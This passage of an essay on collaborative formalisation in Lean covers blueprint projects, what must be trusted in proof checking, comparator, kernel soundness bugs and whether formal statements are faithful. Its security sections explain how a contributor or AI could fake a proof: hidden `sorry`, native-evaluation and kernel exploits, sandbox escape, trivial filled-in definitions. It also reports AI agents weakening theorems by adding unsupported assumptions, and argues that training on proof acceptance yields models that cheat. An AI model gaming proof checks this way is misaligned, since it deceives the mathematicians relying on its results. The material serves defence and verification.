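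The structure also suited automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs on their own. If one law implies another, some sequence of substitutions using the first law turns one side of the second into the other. A program can search for that sequence without any information about the rest of the project. Contributors then wrote other programs to translate the results into Lean. Language models were much less useful at the time. Contributors used them mainly to write code for the project's web pages, although ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law.

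About two dozen of the false implications needed special constructions. The hardest concerned these two laws:

- Law 1729: x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)
- Law 817: x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x))

Contributors needed several months to find and formalise a magma that satisfies the first law but not the second. Several people wrote the Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long, and revised the blueprint and the code together. For this problem they worked much as they would on an ordinary blueprint project.

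Elsewhere the blueprint had a smaller role. Nobody had proofs of these implications at the start, so the organisers could not plan the lemmas in advance. They tracked progress on a web page that counted the open implications, and used the blueprint mostly to record methods and work out difficult cases.

The Lean code contains 10,657 direct proofs and 586,925 refutations, and ordinary programs derive the rest of the 22 million implications by following chains and mirror images, because compiling them all separately in Lean would take too long. Lean has therefore not checked the complete table as one theorem, and a bug in those programs could put a wrong answer in the table even though every Lean proof is correct. This is unlikely because the derivation is simple, and Bolan and colleagues note that it could in principle be done inside Lean.

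### Polymath and the busy beaver

Mathematicians had worked in large online groups before. In a Polymath project, anyone can help solve a research problem on public blogs and wikis, and human moderators review the contributions and combine them. Bolan and colleagues argue that moderators could not have done this for more than twenty million statements.

That figure somewhat overstates the problem, since moderators could have used the same shortcuts. But almost 600,000 results would still have remained, and at one minute each, checking them would have taken one person about five years of full-time work. The moderators also couldn't have accepted work from trusted contributors without checking it, because many of the informal proofs contained serious errors.

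The Busy Beaver Challenge was more similar to this project. It studied Turing machines, which are simple models of computers that follow a fixed table of rules. The busy beaver problem is to find the largest number of steps a machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops, ignoring machines that run forever. For five states the answer is 47,176,870. To prove it, volunteers had to show that every other five-state machine either stops by then or never stops, which they did by analysing about 180 million machines. They checked the analysis in several programming languages, and the final proof is in the proof assistant Coq. As with the magmas, volunteers could divide many similar questions among themselves, and a method that worked on one machine often worked on many more.

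### Claiming tasks automatically

With more than fifty contributors, Tao's hand-kept lists were no longer practical. The Equational Theories Project replaced them with a system on GitHub:

1. An organiser posts a task, often after a discussion on the chat forum.
2. A contributor claims it by leaving a comment. A script makes sure that only one person holds the task at a time.
3. The contributor submits a pull request, or gives the task back.
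4. Scripts compile the code and run further checks, and a maintainer reviews it.
5. The maintainer merges the pull request, and the task closes.

The system saved the organisers a lot of clerical work, but they still had to create the tasks, help people who were stuck and review definitions, which Lean would accept even if they were wrong. Bolan and colleagues compare this job to that of the senior scientists on a large experiment. They regret not having a team of maintainers before the launch. Because there were too few reviewers in the early weeks, contributors developed their own theory of free magmas before anyone realised that Mathlib already had the concept, and by then replacing their version no longer seemed worth the effort.

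### Imperial College's Fermat project

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The papers by Wiles and Taylor that completed the proof total only about 150 pages, but they rely on much earlier work. Buzzard (2026), in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, puts the full proof at 2,000 to 3,000 pages. When he applied for funding in 2023, formalisation projects had covered a few hundred pages at most.

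He therefore promised something smaller, which was to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. The goal is a Lean proof of

(a precise list of theorems from the 1980s) → Fermat's Last Theorem.

This has the same form as a single node of a blueprint. Some of the graph's leaves will have no proof in Lean, and readers will have to accept them based on the published literature. One is Barry Mazur's 1978 theorem. In spring 2026, the blueprint showed it in the same blue as Wiles's theorem, although Buzzard planned to assume Mazur's theorem and prove Wiles's.

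Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem* credits Richard Taylor with planning almost the whole route of the proof, in discussions with Buzzard. The proof is more modern than the one from the 1990s. A British research council is funding the project until September 2029.

Buzzard spent most of 2025 working with several others on a proof that a certain space of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions, has finite dimension. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so he could have put it on the list of assumptions, but he wanted the proof because writing it would add some of the main objects of modern number theory to Mathlib. In 2026 he moved to the top of the dependency graph, and began by writing out and lecturing on the argument that derives Fermat's Last Theorem from results known by the 1980s.

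By Buzzard's account, about 30 people were writing code for the project at first, all of them familiar names. Many others offered to help. The project has adopted the Equational Theories Project's system for tasks, in which a person reviews each contribution after the automatic checks. In April 2026 Buzzard expected that contributors would soon need to be at least PhD students in number theory. With good lemmas, a contributor may not need to learn the whole proof, but in this project even a single lemma may involve concepts that take years to learn.

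At that point Buzzard was still confident of finishing the reduction by 2029, but could not see how anyone would formalise the full proof by then. AI agents formalised it in August, following an older route and building partly on his project's code. In *FLT* (2026), posted on his Xena blog on 4 September, he wrote that this achieved some of the grant's aims and went much further than he had promised. He still has to add the fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and create an interactive document in which people can explore the modern proof.

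The first of these depends on human reviewers, who are in short supply. In September, Mathlib had around 3,000 open pull requests, with more than 600 in the active review queue, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

### Why the Fermat project was harder to share

| | Freiman–Ruzsa | Equational Theories | Fermat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the graph | One paper and its prerequisites | Shallow, with mostly separate goals | Very deep, even though it stops at the 1980s |
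| Source of the statements | Tao, working from a finished paper | A rule that lists every law | Buzzard and Taylor, with many definitions missing from Lean |
| Contributors | Tao thanked 19 by name, many of them Lean experts | More than fifty, some without graduate training | About 30 at first, and later specialists |
| Time | Three weeks | Seven months | Five years planned |

Contributors can cite a lemma before anyone has proved it, so a deep graph need not slow them down. But the lemma must first be stated in Lean, and the concepts it uses may not be available there. Tao needed entropy, which volunteers set up in a few days. Number theorists need far more. Buzzard, in *On the ingredients for Fermat*, says that at his weekly seminar in London he regularly hears people prove theorems that cannot be stated in Lean.

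A new definition can be slow to write even when the concept is standard. Mathlib's contributors spent many months on the definition of a Riemannian manifold, a smooth and possibly curved space with a way to measure lengths and angles. They had to try different versions because later theorems would depend on the choice. Work like this is hard to hand to strangers, because Lean can check whether a proof is finished but not whether a definition will be convenient to use in later proofs.

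Buzzard anticipated the difficulty in December 2023, when he asked during a discussion of the Freiman–Ruzsa project for red to mark nodes that had neither a proof nor a written plan. Blue could then mark, as it had for Tao's volunteers, a task that somebody could probably finish in a few sessions without reading the paper. Utensil Song, who had adapted the blueprint software to the current version of Lean, pointed out that one mathematician could break the Freiman–Ruzsa proof into manageable pieces almost alone, but that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would need several.

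The Fermat project had more offers of help than lemmas ready to hand out, so the number of volunteers was not its main limit.

### Famous leaders and chosen targets

These projects attracted an unusual amount of help, which a good blueprint makes possible but does not guarantee. Massot wrote after the Freiman–Ruzsa project that if Peter Scholze or Tao starts a formalisation, 15 people join instantly, and that "it simply doesn't work otherwise". On the same day in December 2023, another team finished formalising Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes, a large class of exponents. That team also had a blueprint but no rush of volunteers, and the work went much more slowly. Dillies was running a third blueprint project, on sets of numbers without evenly spaced triples, and was practically its only contributor.

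The organisers also chose their targets carefully. Tao and his colleagues picked the question about magmas because it suited large groups of people and computers. Buzzard says the formalisation community in general has been clever at choosing theorems that look impressive but are within reach of its tools. Many of the famous early successes, such as the Kepler conjecture, are about objects a first-year student can understand. Massot estimated that at least 2,000 mathematics papers appeared online during the three weeks it took to formalise one.

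None of the projects had a control group. Nobody formalised the Freiman–Ruzsa theorem again without a blueprint or with an unknown leader, so we can't tell how much of the speed came from the method and how much from Tao's reputation and the Lean experts it attracted. The regular primes project is the closest comparison, but it dealt with different mathematics.

The cases provide even less evidence about dishonest contributors. The Equational Theories Project ran extra checks for proofs that exploit loopholes in Lean, but volunteers in all three projects had good reason to want the proofs to be right.

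## What must be trusted when the contributor is not

The volunteers in those three projects wanted correct proofs. Someone paid for each accepted lemma, or an AI system, might settle for any file that gets past the checks. Whether organisers can safely accept work from such contributors depends on the trusted part of the system, meaning everything whose failure could make a false theorem look proved.

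*Trust*, a chapter of ammkrn's guide to the kernel, goes through what belongs to it. Anyone who relies on an ordinary Lean proof assumes that:

- Lean's logic is consistent. (Logicians have proved this on the assumption that a strengthened version of standard set theory is consistent.)
- The kernel applies the rules of that logic correctly.
- Lean has translated the text of the theorem into the expression a reader would expect.
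- The computer and its operating system work properly.

The contributor is not on the list, and neither are the tactics that built the proof.

### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean reference manual calls a proof honest if its author is trying to create a valid proof, even if the attempt contains mistakes or buggy tactics. It calls code malicious if it is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

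That is a sensible precaution even if most AI-written proofs don't exploit bugs. Developers can train a model by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts its proof, and a false proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a real one. Max, who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, argues that this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat, and sees no reason why Lean should be an exception.

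Organisers need stronger checks against malicious contributors, who can look for a kernel bug and build a proof around it. An honest author would have to hit the bug by accident, with exactly the right kind of mistake.

### From tick marks to comparator

The manual describes four checks, in order of strength. Suppose a contributor wants credit for a lemma without proving it.

The easiest way to cheat is to leave a `sorry` in the proof. Lean's editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, and a theorem with its own `sorry` does not get them. The ticks also guard against accidental bugs in tactics, and against mistaking a proof that Lean is still checking in the background for one it has accepted. They are enough for everyday work, provided that the imported files were written in good faith and contain no false axioms.

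A contributor can hide a `sorry` less obviously by putting it in a lemma in another file and citing that lemma. The ticks then appear, because the theorem does follow from the lemma. `#print axioms` reveals the `sorry`, along with any axiom the contributor has invented. But its output is reliable only if the kernel has checked everything Lean has recorded as a theorem.

A contributor who knows Lean's internals can write a program that records a theorem without sending it to the kernel, and the list of axioms then looks normal. A tool called lean4checker reads the theorems from the project's compiled files and runs their proofs through the kernel. This also catches bugs in how Lean keeps track of what it has checked. The manual recommends running the tool automatically on a project's code, partly as a deterrent. A determined attacker could still store malformed files, change how Lean reads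 the theorem's statement, or take over the computer during compilation.

Comparator is Lean's defence against such an attacker. The organiser writes a challenge file that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the contributor supplies a solution file with the same statement and a proof. For the theorem that 2 + 2 = 4, the challenge would end in `sorry` and the solution in `rfl`.

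Comparator then goes through these steps:

1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can change on the computer.
2. It exports the definitions, statements and proofs from each file as plain data.
3. It compares the two statements, including every definition they use, directly or indirectly.
4. It checks that the solution uses only the axioms that the organiser has permitted.
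5. It runs the solution's proofs through Lean's kernel and, with the setting `--paranoid`, through several others.

Comparing the definitions catches a contributor who redefines a symbol so that the theorem looks right on the screen but means something easier.

Comparator still depends on Lean's logic, its own code and the sandbox. At least one of the kernels must also be free of whatever bug the proof exploits. The organiser must get the challenge file and everything it imports right, since comparator cannot check whether the statement is the intended one. The documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, adds practical conditions, such as not compiling the solution outside the sandbox before running comparator, because the solution could alter the challenge file to require a different proof.

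A challenge can also leave a definition for the contributor to fill in, but comparator then guarantees much less. In the documentation's example, the organiser wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The contributor is supposed to fill in "true" or "false" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. But the contributor could fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof of equivalence is then trivial and every check passes, though the organiser has learned nothing. So somebody has to read the answer or check it with another program.

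Lean's developers made comparator for a series of competitions in which AI models write proofs. The manual says only high-risk cases should need it, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes and unaligned AI. But the manual also recommends comparator whenever a proof might be malicious, and it counts unreviewed AI proofs as malicious. A project that accepts many of them should therefore use comparator routinely.

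### Why the build needs a sandbox

Nobody has to trust the program that finds a proof, because the kernel checks the resulting expression. But contributors normally send Lean source code, and Lean has to run parts of it to produce that expression. The code can contain new tactics and notation, which are programs with access to the computer's files. Thomas and Max explain that a contributor can replace the code that interprets the word `theorem`, so that what follows means something different. Just importing a file can also start a program, which might alter the copy of Lean on the disk. According to the manual, once an attacker has compromised the computer, no later check on it means anything.

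Lean cannot ban these features, because mathematicians use them to write notation and tactics, and Lean's own documentation system uses them to change how Lean reads a file. Comparator instead runs the contributor's code only inside the sandbox. Thomas describes the exported file as a "narrow, inert channel" between the attacker and everyone else. It contains expressions for a kernel to check but no code to run. Comparator also avoids loading the compiled files that lean4checker reads, because Lean places those directly in memory, where a malformed file could do damage.

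People must now also trust the sandbox, which has had problems. Comparator currently uses one called landrun, and its documentation includes an extra command to block a known vulnerability until a new version of Linux fixes it.

### The Equational Theories Project's red team

In October 2024, early in the Equational Theories Project, Tao suggested that volunteers "red team" it by looking for weaknesses as an attacker would. He had in mind both malfunctioning AI and mischievous people. The project already had a separate check for added axioms. In the discussion that followed, Srinivas (2024), in *Authorship, Security, and Red Teaming*, pointed out that compiling the code and running external checkers should be enough in theory, if the kernel has no bugs. Most of the practical risks he listed came from how people ran the project.

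One risk was that Lean would never check a merged file. The server compiled the project by starting from a main file and following its imports. If a maintainer merged a new file outside that chain, Lean would skip it and the server would report no errors. In a blueprint for a single theorem, somebody would notice as soon as another file needed the lemma. In the Equational Theories Project, most results were separate goals, so other files did not need to import many of them.

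Daniel Weber proposed an automatic check that every file is imported, like the one Mathlib has. Eric Wieser suggested configuring the project so that Lean builds every file without needing a list. Srinivas was not sure that Wieser's suggestion would solve similar problems deeper in the project.

Another risk was that a contributor could change the scripts that run the checks. These scripts are usually in the same repository as the proofs, so a single pull request could add a bad proof and switch off the check that would catch it. Some contributions were more than 100,000 lines long, and Srinivas said he could only be sure that they had been properly included and that they compiled.

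Nobody needs to read 100,000 lines of proof if the kernel checks them. The danger is that such a large contribution also contains a small change to a script, a definition or a piece of notation. Maintainers can have a program flag any change outside the proofs, so a person only has to read those few lines.

Srinivas also asked what should happen to a banned contributor's work. Tao's first reaction was that the project should remove it if this was reasonably easy, and otherwise keep it and explain why. Their concerns were about credit, licences and reputation, and nobody suggested that the banned person's proofs would become less reliable.

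### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Some proofs contain long calculations. The kernel can do these, but often slowly, so Lean also offers native evaluation, which compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. Anyone who accepts a proof that uses native evaluation must trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. They must also trust any faster versions of functions that programmers have written to replace the originals, because these might not behave in exactly the same way.

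The compiled version of one such function did not match its definition in Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security company found the fault in September 2026, while using GPT-5.6 to try out a method of reviewing code. The function cuts a piece out of a text. For one extreme input, it returned an empty text according to its definition, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. The company used ordinary evaluation to prove that the result was empty and native evaluation to prove that it was not. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem.

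The theorem had its blue ticks, but its proof relied on an axiom that native evaluation had added. The kernel made no mistake in accepting that axiom. `#print axioms` listed it, with `native` in its name, alongside the three standard axioms. Comparator would have rejected the proof unless the organiser had permitted the extra axiom.

Lean's developers merged a fix for the more dangerous part of the bug, which affected the computer's memory, about three hours after the report. They fixed the mismatch itself within five days.

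### Bugs in the kernel

A faulty kernel is more serious, because it doesn't show up in the list of axioms. *Trust* suggests checking a proof with several kernels. A false proof then passes only if every kernel wrongly accepts it, so people only have to trust that the kernels don't all fail on the same proof.

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release note from Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit this bug only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, which comparator prevents.

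The other bug could get past comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The proof contained no `sorry`. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

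An article by de Moura, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains what happened. Lean's kernel had skipped a check on part of an unusual kind of definition. Nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did make that check, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug that caused it to wrongly accept the part Lean's kernel never inspected. Kumar's file therefore passed both kernels. An up-to-date nanoda rejected the file.

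De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that people must keep both kernels up to date. The Lean (2026) release note gives the same advice to anyone who must deal with malicious proofs.

The incident also shows why checking a proof with several kernels protects less well against attackers than against accidents. Suppose each of two kernels misses one bad proof in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will miss an accidental error only once in a million. That calculation does not apply to a file that somebody has built to exploit a known bug in each kernel.

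Two kernels can also have the same bug. Later Lean release notes describe a false proof that exploited a single missing check and that nanoda also accepted. The developers believe that another checker, lean4lean, would have rejected it. With the Collatz proof, by contrast, lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel, because its code for handling those definitions was translated from the official code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean is not really an independent implementation.

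Lean now comes with five kernels: the official one, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The manual describes the last two as verified, meaning that their developers have proved the code correct. Lean4lean is partly verified, but its verification is written in Lean, so people need some other reason to trust a Lean kernel before they can rely on that verification.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, tests many more. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers written in languages from Rust and Haskell to COBOL and TeX, though several were variants of the same program. Each had to reject 97 invalid proofs and accept 150 valid ones, which ranged from single definitions to the whole of Mathlib. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel rejected all 97, as did nanoda and lean4lean. Lean4lean also rejected seven valid proofs, which is inconvenient but cannot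 make a false theorem look proved.

A checker can pass all of these tests and still have an unknown bug. *Lean4Lean* (2024) points out that such bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never thought of the possible error, and so never wrote a test for it. The Arena can test every checker for a mistake found in one of them, but only after someone has found it.

### Does this remove trust or only move it?

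Organisers no longer have to trust each contributor, but they now have to trust kernels, sandboxes and comparator. A sceptic could say this only moves the problem. The usual reply is that the trusted part is small, fixed and shared by all proofs.

The kernel is small compared with what it checks. In *Trusted codebase size*, a discussion started by Dvořák (2025), Floris van Doorn roughly estimated 20,000 lines for the official kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for each of two external checkers. A single contribution to the Equational Theories Project could be five times as long as the official kernel, and the machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. But using Comparator also means trusting the operating system, the sandbox and all the definitions behind the challenge, which for most theorems include parts of Mathlib.

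Contributors cannot change the kernel, which is what matters for security. They can write any proof they like, but the same rules apply to all of them. Calling the kernel "fixed" is less accurate, since its developers changed it twice in one week in July.

Because the proofs share a kernel, one bug puts them all in doubt, but one repair protects them all, and people can recheck old proofs automatically. In the Arena's measurements, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, and the fastest checker needs about one minute. A journal that discovers a referee's blind spot has no comparable way to recheck all the papers that referee approved.

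The reply is convincing for honest contributors. An accidental mistake could still get through if it matched a bug in every kernel, but nothing suggests that this is common. The risk is harder to predict when capable AI systems search for bugs on purpose or because training rewards them for it. AI helped people find both July bugs and the September fault. Such help lets developers repair faults sooner but also makes attacks easier.

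Max has bet Thomas $256 that, within a year, somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated proof of an apparently significant result that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of discussion among experienced Lean programmers. Max expects AI to become steadily better at this kind of deception, and points out that attackers have broken other systems in ways the designers never imagined, including by exploiting the physics of computer chips.

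Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will notice quickly. To escape notice, a false proof has to look normal in every tool used to inspect the exported file, and programmers can use as many tools as they like. The Collatz proof failed one such inspection. If somebody writes out its faulty definition as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the kernel receives it. Thomas worries more about a small exploit hidden in a huge proof, since AI can easily produce 100 million lines.

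The Collatz case supports Thomas, since reviewers soon spotted the trick in the proof, but Kumar was not trying to hide it for long. The bet also covers proofs whose statement is subtly wrong, and Thomas admits to having thought less about that possibility. Checking with more kernels would not catch such an error, because the proof would be valid.

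## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The kernel checks that an expression has a given type, and that type is the only version of the theorem it receives. Names and comments do not affect the check, so a theorem called `fermat` could have the statement 2 + 2 = 4. A formal statement is faithful if it expresses what the people who asked for it meant. Somebody has to check this by comparing the statement with something outside Lean, such as the textbook or research paper it came from.

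### Three ways to get a statement wrong

Lean accepts this theorem, with no `sorry` and no extra axioms:

```
theorem surprise (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

A statement about every natural number below 0 applies to nothing, because there are no such numbers. A statement is vacuous if nothing can satisfy its assumptions, and anyone can then prove it, whatever its conclusion. The impossible assumption is easy to spot here, but several conditions that each look reasonable can also be impossible to satisfy together.

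Other statements lack a hypothesis. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate textbook statements into Lean. One statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook statement is about invertible matrices, but the translation omits that condition. Mathlib defines an "inverse" for every matrix and uses the zero matrix when no true inverse exists, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets all the conditions in Lean but does not contain the identity. One of the translation's three reviewers gave it 10 out of 10.

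A definition can also differ from the usual one. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (Shum, 2026) gives an example from a probability textbook. The variance of a random quantity is its average squared distance from the mean, and for some distributions this average is infinite. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib's integral returns 0 when the true integral does not exist. An early Lean version of the textbook's variance used Mathlib's integral without requiring the true integral to exist. It compiled, but it could give a variance of 0 for a distribution whose variance is infinite. The repaired version requires a proof that the average is finite before it gives a number.

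The more dangerous of these mistakes make a statement too weak, for example by adding a hypothesis or using an easier definition. The proof may then go through, and nothing in Lean's output reveals the problem. Leaving out a hypothesis makes the statement too strong, and failed attempts to prove it tend to expose the mistake.

### The argument for auditing only a core

Nobody can read every statement in a project with tens of thousands of lemmas. Organisers can instead read an audited core, which contains the goal, its definitions and perhaps the main lemmas. The argument for this has three premises:

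1. The goal's formal statement is faithful.
2. Every definition the goal uses, directly or through other definitions, is the intended one.
3. The kernel accepts a complete proof of the goal from the standard axioms.

If these hold, the theorem people wanted is true, whatever the intermediate lemmas mean.

If one of those lemmas is false, nobody can prove it, provided Lean's logic is consistent and the kernel works. The goal then stays open until someone finds a proof that doesn't use the lemma. Chen and colleagues warn that a flawed statement "contaminates everything above it", because every proof that cites it relies on the error. This can waste a lot of work, but it cannot make a false goal look proved.

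A wrong definition matters only if the statement of the goal depends on it. The machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains theorems named after Ribet and Mazur that cover only the cases the proof needs, and its definition of a modular elliptic curve refers to one chosen equation for the curve. None of this affects the goal, which involves only whole numbers and their powers. If the goal had been to prove that certain elliptic curves are modular, someone would have had to read that definition and everything it depends on.

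The second premise needs particular care if the organiser leaves a definition for the contributor to fill in, as in the Riemann hypothesis challenge described earlier. Lean's documentation also has a harmless example, in which the contributor must supply a number called `large` and prove that it is greater than 37. The answer 38 passes, which is fine if any such number will do, but an organiser who wants something more has to state it in the theorem. Otherwise the contributor's definition becomes part of the core, and a person has to read it after the proof arrives. Definitions can also be left open by accident. A manual review in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found a `sorry` in the central definition of a supposedly successful formalisation.

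The argument saves little work for a textbook, where readers may want to cite almost any theorem. Shum's book has 81 definitions and 127 theorems, besides its examples and problems, and nearly all of them are goals. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for formalising long documents, reports that a human expert checked every textbook statement the system was to prove and found them all faithful to the source.

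An intermediate lemma can later become a goal when somebody reuses it. The documentation for the Fermat proof warns that none of its restricted theorems "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". Prove2Me has a similar risk because it encourages contributors to reuse proved lemmas from other projects, and no human has audited most of those lemmas. A proof that cites one is still valid, but someone who finds the lemma through its plain-language description may think it proves more than it does.

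### Audited missions and read-back

Prove2Me organises its projects as missions. A person called the captain proposes a goal, and the captain's AI agent drafts the formal statement, the definitions it needs and a list of main lemmas. The main lemmas are included because, without an agreed version, several agents may formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways and be unable to use each other's work. Before publication, the captain has to confirm each statement with a separate click, and a moderator reviews the mission. Agents can then add as many other lemmas as they like.

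Many captains cannot read Lean well enough to judge a statement, so the platform adds a step called read-back. A separate agent translates the Lean statement and the definitions it depends on into ordinary mathematics, and the captain compares the translation with the source. The agent is not shown the source, because an agent that had seen it might fill in a hypothesis missing from the Lean statement without noticing.

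Chen and colleagues show a read-back for a problem about writing n! as a product of distinct whole numbers between n + 1 and some limit M. If such numbers exist, the unused numbers in that range multiply to M!/(n!)². The Lean statement is that a set with product n! exists exactly when a set with product M!/(n!)² does. The agent pointed out that the statement does not require the two sets to be complementary, that either set may be empty, with a product of 1, and that n = 0 is included. A captain might easily miss these details in the Lean code.

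Read-back has weaknesses. The agent may describe a definition by its usual meaning instead of working out what the code says, which is the mistake that needs catching. Names and comments can also reveal the source, and the example includes a comment that calls the statement a "complement formulation". A captain can also click without reading.

The damage from a bad translation is limited. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model judges whether a Lean statement matches a paper, while an ordinary program searches for any `sorry` the proof depends on. The model may wrongly label a statement as faithful, but its mistakes cannot make an unproved theorem look proved.

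### Assumptions added during the proof

A formal statement can be faithful at the start and change while agents try to prove it. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, saw this when AI agents formalised parts of a standard statistics textbook. An agent that could not prove a step sometimes added the missing fact to the main theorem as an assumption. The theorem still compiled, with no `sorry` and no extra axioms.

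One theorem in the book gives a lower limit on the worst-case error of any estimator. It covers "bowl-shaped" penalties, roughly those that never decrease as the error grows. The agents proved a weaker theorem because they added four assumptions that the book does not support. One was that the penalty grows without bound, which excludes, for instance, a penalty that stops rising once the error is large enough.

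In another theorem, an audit rejected two unsupported assumptions, and a later attempt moved them into the definitions, so they no longer appeared in the theorem's own list of assumptions. Wei and colleagues call the first trick "hypothesis laundering" and the second "definition drift". Their auditing agent caught both by checking every assumption, and every part of a new definition, against the book. It accepts an assumption if the book states or implies it, or if Lean needs it to express the same idea. Otherwise, the agents must look for another proof unless a person approves the exception. The five main theorems ended up with no unsupported assumptions. This case history covers only one project, so it shows that the method can catch such errors but not how many it misses.

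Sometimes it is unclear which text a formal statement should match. The book states the theorem about worst-case error for any bowl-shaped penalty, but its proof begins by adding two assumptions. Wei and colleagues included both assumptions in their Lean statement, so their theorem is faithful to what the book proves but narrower than what it states.

The source can also be wrong. According to one theorem in the textbook Shum was formalising, a function is integrable on a whole interval if it is integrable on two parts of it. An AI agent found a counterexample. The theorem omits a condition it needs, which the book assumes throughout the discussion. After Lean accepts a proof in Shum's project, a reviewer separately checks the statement against the source. If the source passage, the statement or a file the statement relies on later changes, the approval lapses and the reviewer has to check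 again.

### How often translations are faithful

Chen and colleagues justify human auditing partly with a finding that only about 43% of proved statements were faithful. The finding comes from *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether Lean could pick out correct answers to 378 short-answer mathematics problems. One language model proposed solutions, another small model turned the most common answers into Lean statements, and a program tried to prove them.

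This produced 314 proved statements. Many were useless, such as an equation with the same expression on both sides. For a problem whose answer was 129, one statement was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129. One person audited 45 examples, and Bourigault and colleagues used the results to estimate what share of all 314 were useless. In each of the two largest categories, the estimate relies on just six examples. It shows that a proved statement can easily be irrelevant, but it is little evidence about larger models or research mathematics.

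Zhang and colleagues tested eight systems on translating 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as acceptable if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The best system, a GPT-5.2 agent with access to Lean, produced compiling translations for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% were acceptable. Three people reviewed all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but were rejected, and by majority they confirmed 54 as unfaithful, which is more than a quarter of its compiling translations.

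Access to Lean's error messages increased both the number of correct translations and the number of wrong ones that Lean accepted. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which the judges rejected 9. With error messages as its only tool, it produced 203 that compiled, of which the judges rejected 76. An agent that keeps editing a statement until it compiles may change the statement's meaning.

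Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had no tools, but about 95% of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of these. A review by two more recent models attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors and most of the others to mistakes by GPT-5.2. For nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, Lean proved that the two statements were equivalent. But the review had missed about one error in six in an earlier test against human verdicts, Opus 5.5 was judging some of its own work, and nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

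*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent measurement and covers whole research papers. It used agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra to formalise 20 papers on mathematical optimisation, including the proofs. All 20 projects compiled without `sorry`. Four experts, two per paper, compared the statements with the papers and judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. The errors were concentrated in seven papers, and in one of them a quarter of the items were unfaithful. The system could add assumptions to a statement after repeatedly failing to prove it, so some errors probably entered in the way Wei and colleagues describe.

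These percentages do not show a trend, because the texts, systems and standards of judgement all differed. But it seems clear that stronger models with a separate checking step make far fewer mistakes than the 43% figure suggests, though still too many to skip the audit. If each statement independently had a 95.7% chance of being faithful, a core of 20 statements would contain at least one error about 58% of the time.

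People make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand and reviewed each one in depth. AI models then checked the formalisations, including by trying to prove or disprove special cases, and found mistakes in 11 of them. The models also found assumptions missing from 7 of the published papers, nearly all trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ. The logarithm is 0 when ℓ = 1, so the theorem needs the unstated assumption that ℓ is at least 2.

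A single careful review by experts had therefore missed errors in more than a fifth of the formalisations. Human reviewers also disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, any two of them gave the same verdict on only 70% to 75% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected. An audit by both people and AI is safer than an audit by either alone, and people still have to decide whether a reported error is real.

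### False statements in the Fermat proof

For the August 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line goal, and AI agents wrote the other statements. The argument for an audited core implies that nobody had to check whether these other statements said what was meant. But trying to prove a false one could have wasted days, so other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it.

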